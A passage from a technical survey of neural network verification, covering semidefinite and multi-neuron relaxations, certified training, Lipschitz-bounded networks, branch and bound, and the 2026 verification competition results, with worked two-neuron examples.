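The last condition says that h is either 0 or z. It isn't linear, so the method replaces every product of two quantities, such as h₁² or h₁x₂, with a new variable, which makes all the conditions linear. It then arranges these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of actual products is. In effect, the neurons may take random values, and the quadratic conditions only have to hold on average.

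The example shows what the quadratic conditions add. Let d = h₁ − h₂. Adding h₁² = h₁z₁ and h₂² = h₂z₂ gives

½(y² + d²) = x₁y + x₂d.

Since x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], the right-hand side is at most y + |d|. Rearranging gives

(y − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2,

so y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The semidefinite relaxation yields exactly this bound. It proves that y is at most 2.5, which none of the methods above could do with these two neurons handled separately.

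The bound is still above the true maximum of 2. At the relaxation's best solution, the average of (h₁ − z₁)(h₂ − z₂) is about −0.21, although neither factor can be negative for real ReLUs. A doubly non-negative relaxation also requires such products to be non-negative, which rules out this solution and gives a tighter bound. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the same two neurons. In the paper's tests on random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, its version of the doubly non-negative method found the exact answer in 95% of cases. The ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew.

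These networks are tiny. Each step of a standard solver takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix size, and the matrix grows with the number of neurons. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the solver ran out of memory on a network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons each. Their method is faster because it replaces the large matrix with a product of much smaller ones, but the resulting problem can have several local optima. Only the global optimum is sure to give a sound bound, so a separate check must confirm that the method has found it. For now, that check is a semidefinite problem as large as the original.

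Semidefinite methods are more practical when combined with linear bounds than when used alone. They help most when the input set is a Euclidean ball, which contains all inputs within a given straight-line distance of a chosen one. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reduces the precision lost by using this box and runs on networks with 65,000 neurons, whereas Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of pure semidefinite methods at about 10,000.

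SDP-CROWN intersects the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. Chiu and colleagues' 2026 method also keeps the tilted shape that an affine layer produces. On five image classifiers, it raised certified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the previous best methods.

### Cost and current tools

For the two-neuron network, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Range of y | Proves y ≤ 3.5 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 | Main cost |
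|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | No | No | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | Yes | No | One column of coefficients per noise symbol |
| Linear bounds | [0, 3] | Yes | No | Back-substitution for every neuron |
| Triangles with linear programs | [0, 3] | Yes | No | Two linear programs per neuron |
| Semidefinite relaxation | [0, 2.41] | Yes | Yes | Cubic time per solver step |
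| Exact | [0, 2] | Yes | Yes | Exponential in the worst case |

How far a method scales also depends on the software. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which computes in advance every part of the analysis that depends only on the network's architecture. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the bounds. On one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, Scepter completed DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any of the other DeepPoly programs completed had about 968,000 neurons. With zonotopes, the largest network Scepter completed had 558,000 neurons. These figures don't measure how tight the bounds are.

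α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest described by Ladner and colleagues, is built around linear bounds with optimized slopes. Vibecheck, which came second, combines zonotopes, star sets and slope optimization. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, in third place, uses several kinds of zonotopes, and CORA, in sixth, also uses zonotopes. NNV and nnenum use star sets.

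Most of these tools also split a query into cases when the first bounds are too loose. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, looks for a counterexample, tries CROWN, then tries α-CROWN, and if all three fail it returns "unknown" instead of splitting. It finished ninth out of 13, although the tools ranked below it had all entered fewer benchmarks.

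## What coarse abstractions cannot prove, and networks trained to suit them

A relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be no tighter than the triangle relaxation. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much the barrier matters in practice. They unified existing verifiers based on linear relaxations in one framework and computed the best bounds it allows for ReLU networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. According to Baader and colleagues, these bounds still left a substantial gap, on a wide range of networks, between the share of images that a verifier can prove robust and the share that resist known attacks. The shortcuts in the older verifiers were therefore not the only reason their bounds were loose.

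A verifier can get past the barrier by relaxing a ReLU together with all the inputs that feed into it, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) proposes. The two-neuron network from the comparison of intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds shows why this helps. It computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The true maximum is 2, but triangles give 3. The first ReLU is at most 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative. For the same reason, the second is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. A triangle misses them because they depend on x₂ separately, not only on the sum or difference inside the ReLU. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm using such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

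### Which functions have exact bounds

Many different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact on one and loose on another. Baader and colleagues therefore ask, for each relaxation, which functions have at least one ReLU network for which it gives exact output bounds on every box of inputs. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the only kind a ReLU network can compute. The results for functions of one input are as follows.

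| Relaxation | All monotone functions | All convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| Linear bounds | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangles | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Intervals handle monotone functions, which only rise or only fall, when the network builds them from simple steps. One such step, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. The inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one everything above 1, and interval arithmetic tracks both cuts exactly. Any rising function is a constant plus a sum of such steps with different positions and heights. All the steps reach their highest value at the right end of the input interval, so the sum of their upper bounds, plus the constant, is the function's value there.

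This fails for |x|, which is convex but not monotone. The obvious network is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1] each term reaches 1, but at different inputs, so intervals give an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that no ReLU network for |x| avoids this looseness on every interval. Triangles avoid it because their upper bounds on the two terms, ½(1 + x) and ½(1 − x), add to 1.

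Triangles are also exact on more networks than linear bounds are. Another network for |x| is 2·ReLU(x) − x. A verifier that always uses 0 as the lower bound for the ReLU can prove only that the output is at least −x, which may be −1. The triangle adds a second lower bound, ReLU(x) ≥ x, so the output is at least both x and −x and is therefore never negative. A convex function with a flat bottom and ten kinks can be written as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 one-layer networks of this type, which differ in the direction each ReLU faces. Triangles are exact on all of them, while linear bounds with a fixed slope of 0 are exact on only one.

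Baader and colleagues prove that even for a function of two inputs as simple as max(x, y), no ReLU network has exact triangle bounds on every box. This is surprising because max never decreases when either input increases, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range. The most direct network, for example, computes y + ReLU(x − y). On the square [0, 1]², the triangle's upper bound for the ReLU is ½(x − y) + ½, so the upper bound for the output is ½(x + y) + ½. At x = y = 1 this is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1.

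More elaborate networks do not help. A ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear on each, so somewhere on the line x = y there is a small square in which every ReLU is always on, always off, or switches exactly on that line. Within this square, the switching ReLUs can be merged, layer by layer, into a single ReLU(x − y) plus a linear term without loosening the triangle bounds. The merged network must still equal max(x, y), so it is the direct network. Its upper bound on a square of side s is too high by s/2, so the original network's bound is too high by at least that much.

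The theorem does allow exact bounds on one chosen box. Consider

g(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − (y + ReLU(x − y))),

which equals max(x, y) on [0, 1]². Plain intervals put the inner sum in [0, 2], the outer ReLU then cuts it off at 1, and the result is [0, 1], the exact range. On the smaller square [0, ½]², however, intervals still give [0, 1], which is twice as wide as the true range.

### Relaxing a whole layer at once

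Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether enough computation would make multi-neuron relaxations exact on every network. They studied the strongest relaxation that works one layer at a time. For each layer, it takes all the input-output pairs that are possible given the previous layer's enclosure and uses their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them.

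Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

where each absolute value takes two more ReLUs. The true minimum of y is 1. If either of the first two ReLUs is off, its term alone contributes |0 − 1| = 1. If both are on, u₁ + u₂ equals −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so y = 2 − (u₁ + u₂) is at least 1.

The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces this midpoint, where y would be 0. The constraints for later layers cannot remove it, because they relate only u and the values computed from it. The best layer-by-layer relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of at most 0, so no such method can prove the true bound y ≥ 0.5.

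Multiplying the output by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times as large. Mao and colleagues prove that for any convex polytope of inputs (with more than one point) and any number T, the computed lower bound on some ReLU network's output is too low by at least T. They also show that the computed range can be any number of times as wide as the true one, a ratio that doesn't depend on the output's units.

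Constraints that span several layers do not remove the limit. A relaxation that covers all the layers jointly is exact, but computing it is no easier than solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that no fixed number of layers is enough, nor is any fixed fraction below 100%. Their proof separates the two halves of a bad network with layers that pass their input on unchanged. The example above has five layers, counting affine steps and ReLUs separately. Adding seven such layers makes twelve, and no six consecutive layers then connect the inputs to the absolute values. A verifier could delete layers that do nothing, so the padding is mainly a device for the proof. The theorem still rules out exact methods that use a convex relaxation with a fixed reach, and it also covers common smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh.

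### Two ways around the limit

Cutting the input set into pieces restores exactness. In the example, one cut along x₂ = 0 raises the best layer-by-layer lower bound from 0 to 2/3 on both halves, which is enough to prove y ≥ 0.5. One more cut in each half, where the smaller of u₁ and u₂ becomes zero, gives the exact value of 1. Mao and colleagues show that the relaxation is exact on any piece that remains a convex polytope after every layer. Some ReLUs may still be unstable in such a piece, so this method never needs more pieces in the worst case than one based on single-neuron bounds, and sometimes needs far fewer. For the maximum of d inputs, they find that single-neuron bounds need 2ᵈ⁻¹ pieces, or 524,288 for 20 inputs, while a multi-neuron relaxation needs only one.

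The other way is to rewrite the network without changing what it computes. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of the output y, one can append neurons that compute

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves every real output unchanged, and a relaxation that treats the two new ReLUs jointly returns exactly [m, n]. It is circular as a verification method because it requires the exact bounds in advance. Mao and colleagues use it to show that any function a ReLU network can compute can be computed by some network with exact multi-neuron bounds.

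They contrast this with the impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations, but the rewriting theorem concerns one fixed input set, while the impossibility result concerns all boxes. On one fixed set, even intervals are exact if the cuts are nested, as in g above. The maximum function, written as y + ReLU(x − y), is a better example of what multi-neuron relaxations add. If the verifier relaxes its single ReLU jointly with x and y, the bounds are exact on every box.

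### Almost exact bounds from intervals

In 2020, before these negative results for multi-neuron relaxations, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a positive result for intervals. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and any tolerance ε > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within ε of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. Baader and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found a more efficient construction in 2022 and extended the result to other activation functions.

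The function |x| shows how this is possible. On [−1, 1], one can cut its height into ten slices and add them up:

|x| = Σ min(0.1, ReLU(x − k/10) + ReLU(−x − k/10)), for k = 0, 1, …, 9.

Each term is the part of |x| that lies between k/10 and (k + 1)/10, and a further ReLU computes the minimum, since min(0.1, v) = 0.1 − ReLU(0.1 − v). On [−1, 1], the two-ReLU network had an upper bound of 2. Here each slice contributes at most 0.1, so the bound is 1, which is exact. On [−0.25, 0.25], the bound is 0.3 instead of 0.25, because the bound for the third slice includes 0.05 twice. The error is at most half the thickness of a slice. Halving the thickness would halve the maximum error and double the number of neurons, but no finite number of slices would make the bounds exact on every interval.

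The positive and negative theorems are therefore compatible. For max(x, y), the impossibility proof guarantees an error of s/2 on some square with sides of length s, which is below any given ε if the square is small enough. The multi-neuron theorem constructs a network on which a given relaxation fails, but the interval theorem can take the function that network computes and construct another network for it on which intervals work well. For the function in Mao and colleagues' example, intervals prove a lower bound of at least 0.99 on some other network.

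This freedom is available during training but not when verifying a finished network. The interval theorem does not guarantee that training will find a suitable network, or that such a network will be small. Wang and colleagues also obtained first results on how hard such networks are to construct.

### Training against the bound

Certified training makes the verifier's bound part of the training objective. For each training image, the trainer uses intervals to compute a lower bound on the margin between the correct class's score and each other score, over the ball around the image. It then computes the loss from these lower bounds instead of the network's actual output. This loss, L_ver, is at least as high as the loss on any image in the ball. Computing the bounds takes only ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can reduce L_ver like any other loss.

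Adversarial training estimates the same worst case from below. It searches the ball for an image with a high loss, L_adv, and trains on that image. The resulting networks may be very robust, but they are hard to verify. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares adversarial training with training on interval bounds, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 98.97% of the test images under attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. A network trained on interval bounds had an accuracy of 98.27% under attack and a certified accuracy of 98.26%, so robustness was neither proved nor disproved for only 0.01% of the test images.

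Interval training works by changing the network to suit intervals, which remain as coarse as before. Intervals lose precision when contributions that depend on the same input cancel, as in x − x. If all the weights are positive, nothing cancels, and intervals are exact. Mao and colleagues mention an earlier result that intervals give good bounds only when the signs of a network's weights are strongly restricted. Such restrictions also limit what a network can learn, which helps explain why certified networks are less accurate on ordinary images.

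Training with intervals has usually given better results than training with tighter relaxations, even though tighter relaxations might be expected to need fewer restrictions. Jovanović and colleagues investigated this paradox in 2022. According to Baader and colleagues' summary of their explanation, a bound must, apart from tightness, vary continuously with the weights and not be too sensitive to them, and only intervals met both conditions among the relaxations studied.

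The two-neuron network illustrates the continuity problem. The area rule for choosing slopes gives a tie there, so a tiny change in the biases can switch the lower bound on both ReLUs from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ z. The lower bound on the output then jumps from 0 to about −2. The gradient does not reflect such jumps, so gradient descent cannot account for them. This is a problem with optimization, so tighter relaxations might still produce better networks if someone solved it, as Baader and colleagues suggest.

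The most successful recent methods use the interval bound less strictly. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, minimizes a weighted average,

α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv,

where a larger α makes the network easier to verify, usually at the cost of ordinary accuracy. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, applies intervals only to a small box around an adversarial image inside the ball. Neither loss has to be an upper bound on the true worst case. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

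Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several methods with equal care and found that part of the apparent progress came from poor tuning of the older ones. Their results also qualify the claim that tighter bounds train worse networks. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output during part of the training. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, it reached 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for pure interval training. At 8/255, the differences between methods were small.

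### How accurate certified networks are

The 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues gives the accuracy of six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
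| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

The certified figures are lower bounds because the verifier timed out on some images, including about one in seven for the wide network at 2/255.

Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right, so certified networks give up a lot of accuracy, especially at the larger radius of 8/255. Certified accuracy at that radius has barely improved since 2021, when interval training by Shi and colleagues reached 34.97%, half a percentage point below the 2026 figure. Standard accuracy there rose more, from 48.94% to 57.19%. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 66.04% over the same period.

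Published results of this kind may also be too optimistic about new images. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test set. They did the same for comparability, but when they tuned on separate images instead, their CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse. The proofs for the test images are still valid, but proofs would probably succeed for a smaller share of new images.

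### Networks with a limited slope

Lipschitz-bounded networks rely on an even simpler abstraction. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A verifier can then ignore everything about the network except its output at one point and the constant L. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a guarantee from a single run of the network. If distances are Euclidean and the highest score exceeds the second highest by m, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of

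m / (L√2).

The √2 appears because a change in the output can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. For example, with L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the class is the same everywhere within a distance of about 0.35.

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For an ordinary trained network, this product is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is tiny. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large margins. Each prediction then comes with a guarantee, even for a new image, without running a separate verifier.

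*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. This makes the product of the layer constants a much tighter bound. Ordinary training updates would destroy orthogonality, so each update instead moves the matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices, with regular corrections for numerical error. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some of its channels by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances are shifts, possibly with a change of sign.

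The table shows certified accuracy at different Euclidean radii for their largest networks. The CIFAR networks were also trained on artificially generated images, and the two ImageNet rows are for separate networks.

| Data set | Standard accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
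| TinyImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the best earlier Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet at radius 1. Making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, doubling the width raised standard accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set.

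These radii are not directly comparable with those for MTL-IBP, which limit the change in each colour value separately. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 36 brightness steps, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only about 0.65 of a step. A rough comparison is still possible because a large enough Euclidean radius covers every change within a per-value limit. Changing every value by two steps gives a Euclidean change of 2√3072, or about 111, steps, so a Euclidean guarantee at 111/255 covers all changes of up to two steps per value. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255 is 55.8%, so converting its Euclidean guarantees in this way would give a certified accuracy of at most 55.8% for the two-step limit. The smaller MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy for that limit is 66.04%, but its standard accuracy is about nine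 percentage points lower than LipNeXt's.

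## Refining an abstraction that is too coarse

When an abstraction is too coarse to settle a query, a verifier can make it more precise and try again. Most tools do this by splitting the query into cases, each of which needs less approximation than the whole. Another approach shrinks the network before verification by merging neurons, then undoes some of the merging if the smaller network is too coarse.

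### Splitting a query into cases

For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], linear bounds give y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the bound reaches 3 but the network outputs 2, so this input is a spurious counterexample.

Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and treats its two states as separate cases. Suppose the verifier starts with the first neuron, h₁.

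- **h₁ off.** Then y = h₂, which is at most 2.
- **h₁ on.** Then h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but h₂ still has the relaxed upper bound ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Together they give y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which is 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The verifier therefore splits h₂ as well.
- **h₁ on, h₂ on.** Then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- **h₁ on, h₂ off.** Then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

The three settled cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2.5. They also give the exact maximum of 2. The verifier didn't need to split h₂ when h₁ was off, because the coarse bound was enough to settle that case. On larger networks, settling a case early can avoid checking millions of further cases.

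The choice of which neuron to split also matters. If the network had a third unstable neuron with almost no effect on y, splitting it first would double the number of cases without tightening the bound in either half. A good choice can also make later neurons stable. For example, an extra neuron max(0, y − 2.5) is unstable under the original bounds but off in all three settled cases.

A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the square at x₁ = 0, linear bounds give y ≤ 4/3 on the left half and y ≤ 8/3 on the right half. Cutting the right half at x₂ = 0 gives y ≤ 2.5 on both quarters, so this proof also takes three cases. Input splitting works for any activation function, but it suits networks with few inputs, because halving every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons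 on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both together.

### Why the search ends

As in Reluplex, splitting neurons gives a complete verifier for ReLU networks with linear specifications, because fixing every neuron's state makes the network linear and there are finitely many combinations of states. The inputs that produce a given combination form a polytope, so a linear program finds the exact maximum of the output over them. If this maximum violates the specification, the input that attains it is a genuine counterexample.

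The last step has to use the conditions that define the case. With both neurons on, y equals 2x₁, and the box of inputs alone shows only that y is at least −2. But this case also requires z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ to be non-negative. Subtracting non-negative multiples of them from y can only lower it, so

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the correct lower bound. β-CROWN (Wang et al., 2021) adjusts these multipliers by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does with slopes, so it can use the conditions without calling a linear-programming solver for every case.

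Input splitting doesn't have the same guarantee. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 2, which holds because the maximum of y is exactly 2. Any box with a corner at (1, 1) contains inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, where h₂ switches, so h₂ stays unstable. If the box has sides of length s, linear bounds give a maximum of 2 + s/2, which is above 2 however small the box is. Splitting h₂ avoids the problem by cutting the square along that line.

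Splitting k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases. Thirty neurons give about a billion, which would take about 12 days at a millisecond each, and every further neuron doubles the time. No known method always avoids this growth, but tools can skip some cases. NeuralSAT does this with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it rules out a combination of neuron states, it records the combination and skips later cases that contain it.

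The sat_relu benchmark in the 2026 competition encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks. For the 50 formulas without a solution, a verifier has to rule out every assignment. Four tools settled all 100 queries, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per query. Another tool, NNV, found solutions for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the others unsatisfiable.

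### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, the organizers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Under the scoring that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool earns ten points for each query it correctly proves or refutes, earns nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries, so the maximum score was 2,400.

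| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |

The winner settled about 94% of the queries. It combines linear bounds computed on a graphics processor with branch and bound and cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver. The same three tools took the top three places in the smaller extended track, in the same order.

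Vibecheck scored within 3% of the winner, which is notable because Claude Code wrote much of the program, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The organizers recorded no wrong answers from it in the regular track. Vibecheck uses established techniques as well as a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that the developers describe as "maybe new". The same group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh with 489.3 points, though it entered only about half as many benchmarks.

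Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, the minimal entry that never splits, gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. Both use the same software library for linear bounds. The table shows how many specifications each proved.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| ReluSplitter | 28 | 96 |
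| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| Certified networks | 0 | 27 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN has other refinements. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify, so a low score there was likely. On the malware classifiers, the first bounds were almost always enough.

The ReluSplitter benchmark shows that networks computing the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Its designers took queries from older benchmarks and rewrote the networks so that stable neurons became unstable but the output stayed the same for every input. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries.

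### Large networks and hard queries

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Each of its 18 queries concerns changes to one photograph. The allowed changes range from altering a single randomly chosen pixel to making small changes in all 150,528 colour values at once. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per query. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

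Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. The CIFAR-100 networks have at most 3.8 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 160 of the 200 queries about them. The difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons are unstable over the input set and how much slack the specification leaves. A change to one pixel may leave nearly all of a large network's neurons stable.

Verification can take a long time even for networks trained to make it easy. Building the benchmark of certified networks involved running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. The timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

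They were unevenly distributed. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, the rate was 6.58% for the standard network and 14.33% for the wider one. With a radius of 8/255, it was only about 1.3% for both, although each query covers a far larger set. Training for a larger radius probably makes a network simpler, so its robustness is easier to prove or refute.

The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to include 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38, with an average time limit of six minutes, and Vibecheck settled 33.

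### Merging neurons into a smaller network

Branch and bound keeps the network as it is and refines the bounds on it. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement instead replaces the whole system with a smaller one. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for model checking, the automated checking of hardware designs and similar systems. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, summarize the procedure as follows:

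1. Build a small system that over-approximates the original.
2. Verify the small system. If it meets the specification, so does the original, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample and test it on the original. If it is genuine, the specification is false.
4. If it is spurious, refine the small system to exclude it, and return to step 2.

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 verifier refined its abstraction after false alarms, but it abstracted only the activation functions and handled networks of a few dozen neurons. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applied this procedure to the network's structure. The method assumes a single output y and a specification of the form y ≤ c. Adding a few neurons puts other specifications in this form. For example, y₂ ≤ y₁ and y₂ ≤ y₃ both hold exactly when ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂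 − y₃) ≤ 0.

The smaller network must never output less than the original, so the method labels each hidden neuron by its effect on the output. A neuron is "increasing" if raising its value raises the output, and "decreasing" if lowering its value raises the output. Many neurons do both, through different connections. The method replaces such a neuron with copies that have the same incoming weights, and divides the outgoing connections among them so that each copy affects the output in only one direction. Each copy computes the same value as the original neuron, so the network's output doesn't change. Elboher and colleagues use up to four copies because they also separate positive from negative outgoing weights, but Liu and colleagues show that two are enough.

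The method can then merge neurons in the same layer that have the same labels. For increasing neurons, each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the largest of the corresponding original weights, and each outgoing weight is their sum. For decreasing neurons, the incoming weights are the smallest instead of the largest. Elboher and colleagues give an example with three increasing neurons:

ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

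The largest incoming weights among the three neurons are 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the merged neuron is ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). If x₁ and x₂ are non-negative, its value is at least as high as that of each original neuron. Its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, so merging them cannot lower the network's output.

### When the larger weight gives a smaller value

x₁ and x₂ must be non-negative, because a larger weight gives a smaller product when the incoming value is negative. Elboher and colleagues justify their example by noting that x₁ and x₂ are outputs of ReLUs. Incoming values are always ReLU outputs from the second hidden layer on, but the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which can be negative.

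The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, shows what can go wrong. Both neurons are increasing, and their incoming weights are 1 and −1, so merging them gives 2·ReLU(x). At x = −1, the original network outputs 1, but the merged network outputs 0. A verifier using the merged network would wrongly conclude that the original network outputs 0 for every x in [−1, 0].

Elboher and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both state their results for every input, but for the first hidden layer the results also require non-negative inputs. This condition is easy to satisfy when the inputs have known lower bounds. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], the verifier can use x′ = x + 1 as the input. The two neurons then become ReLU(x′ − 1) and ReLU(1 − x′). Taking the larger weight and the larger bias gives 2·ReLU(x′ + 1), which equals 2x + 4 on this range. The result is now sound but very coarse, since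 it lies between 2 and 6 while |x| lies between 0 and 1.

### Undoing a merge

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) gives an example of refinement. The original network N has two inputs and two hidden layers, and N(3, 1) = −6. Merging two pairs of neurons in the second hidden layer raises the output for this input to 6. Undoing one of the merges lowers it to 1, which is closer to the original output but still above it.

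In the same example, the specification requires the output to be at most 14 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The merged network violates this at (0, 1), where it outputs 16. The original network outputs 9 there, so the counterexample is spurious and the verifier has to refine the abstraction.

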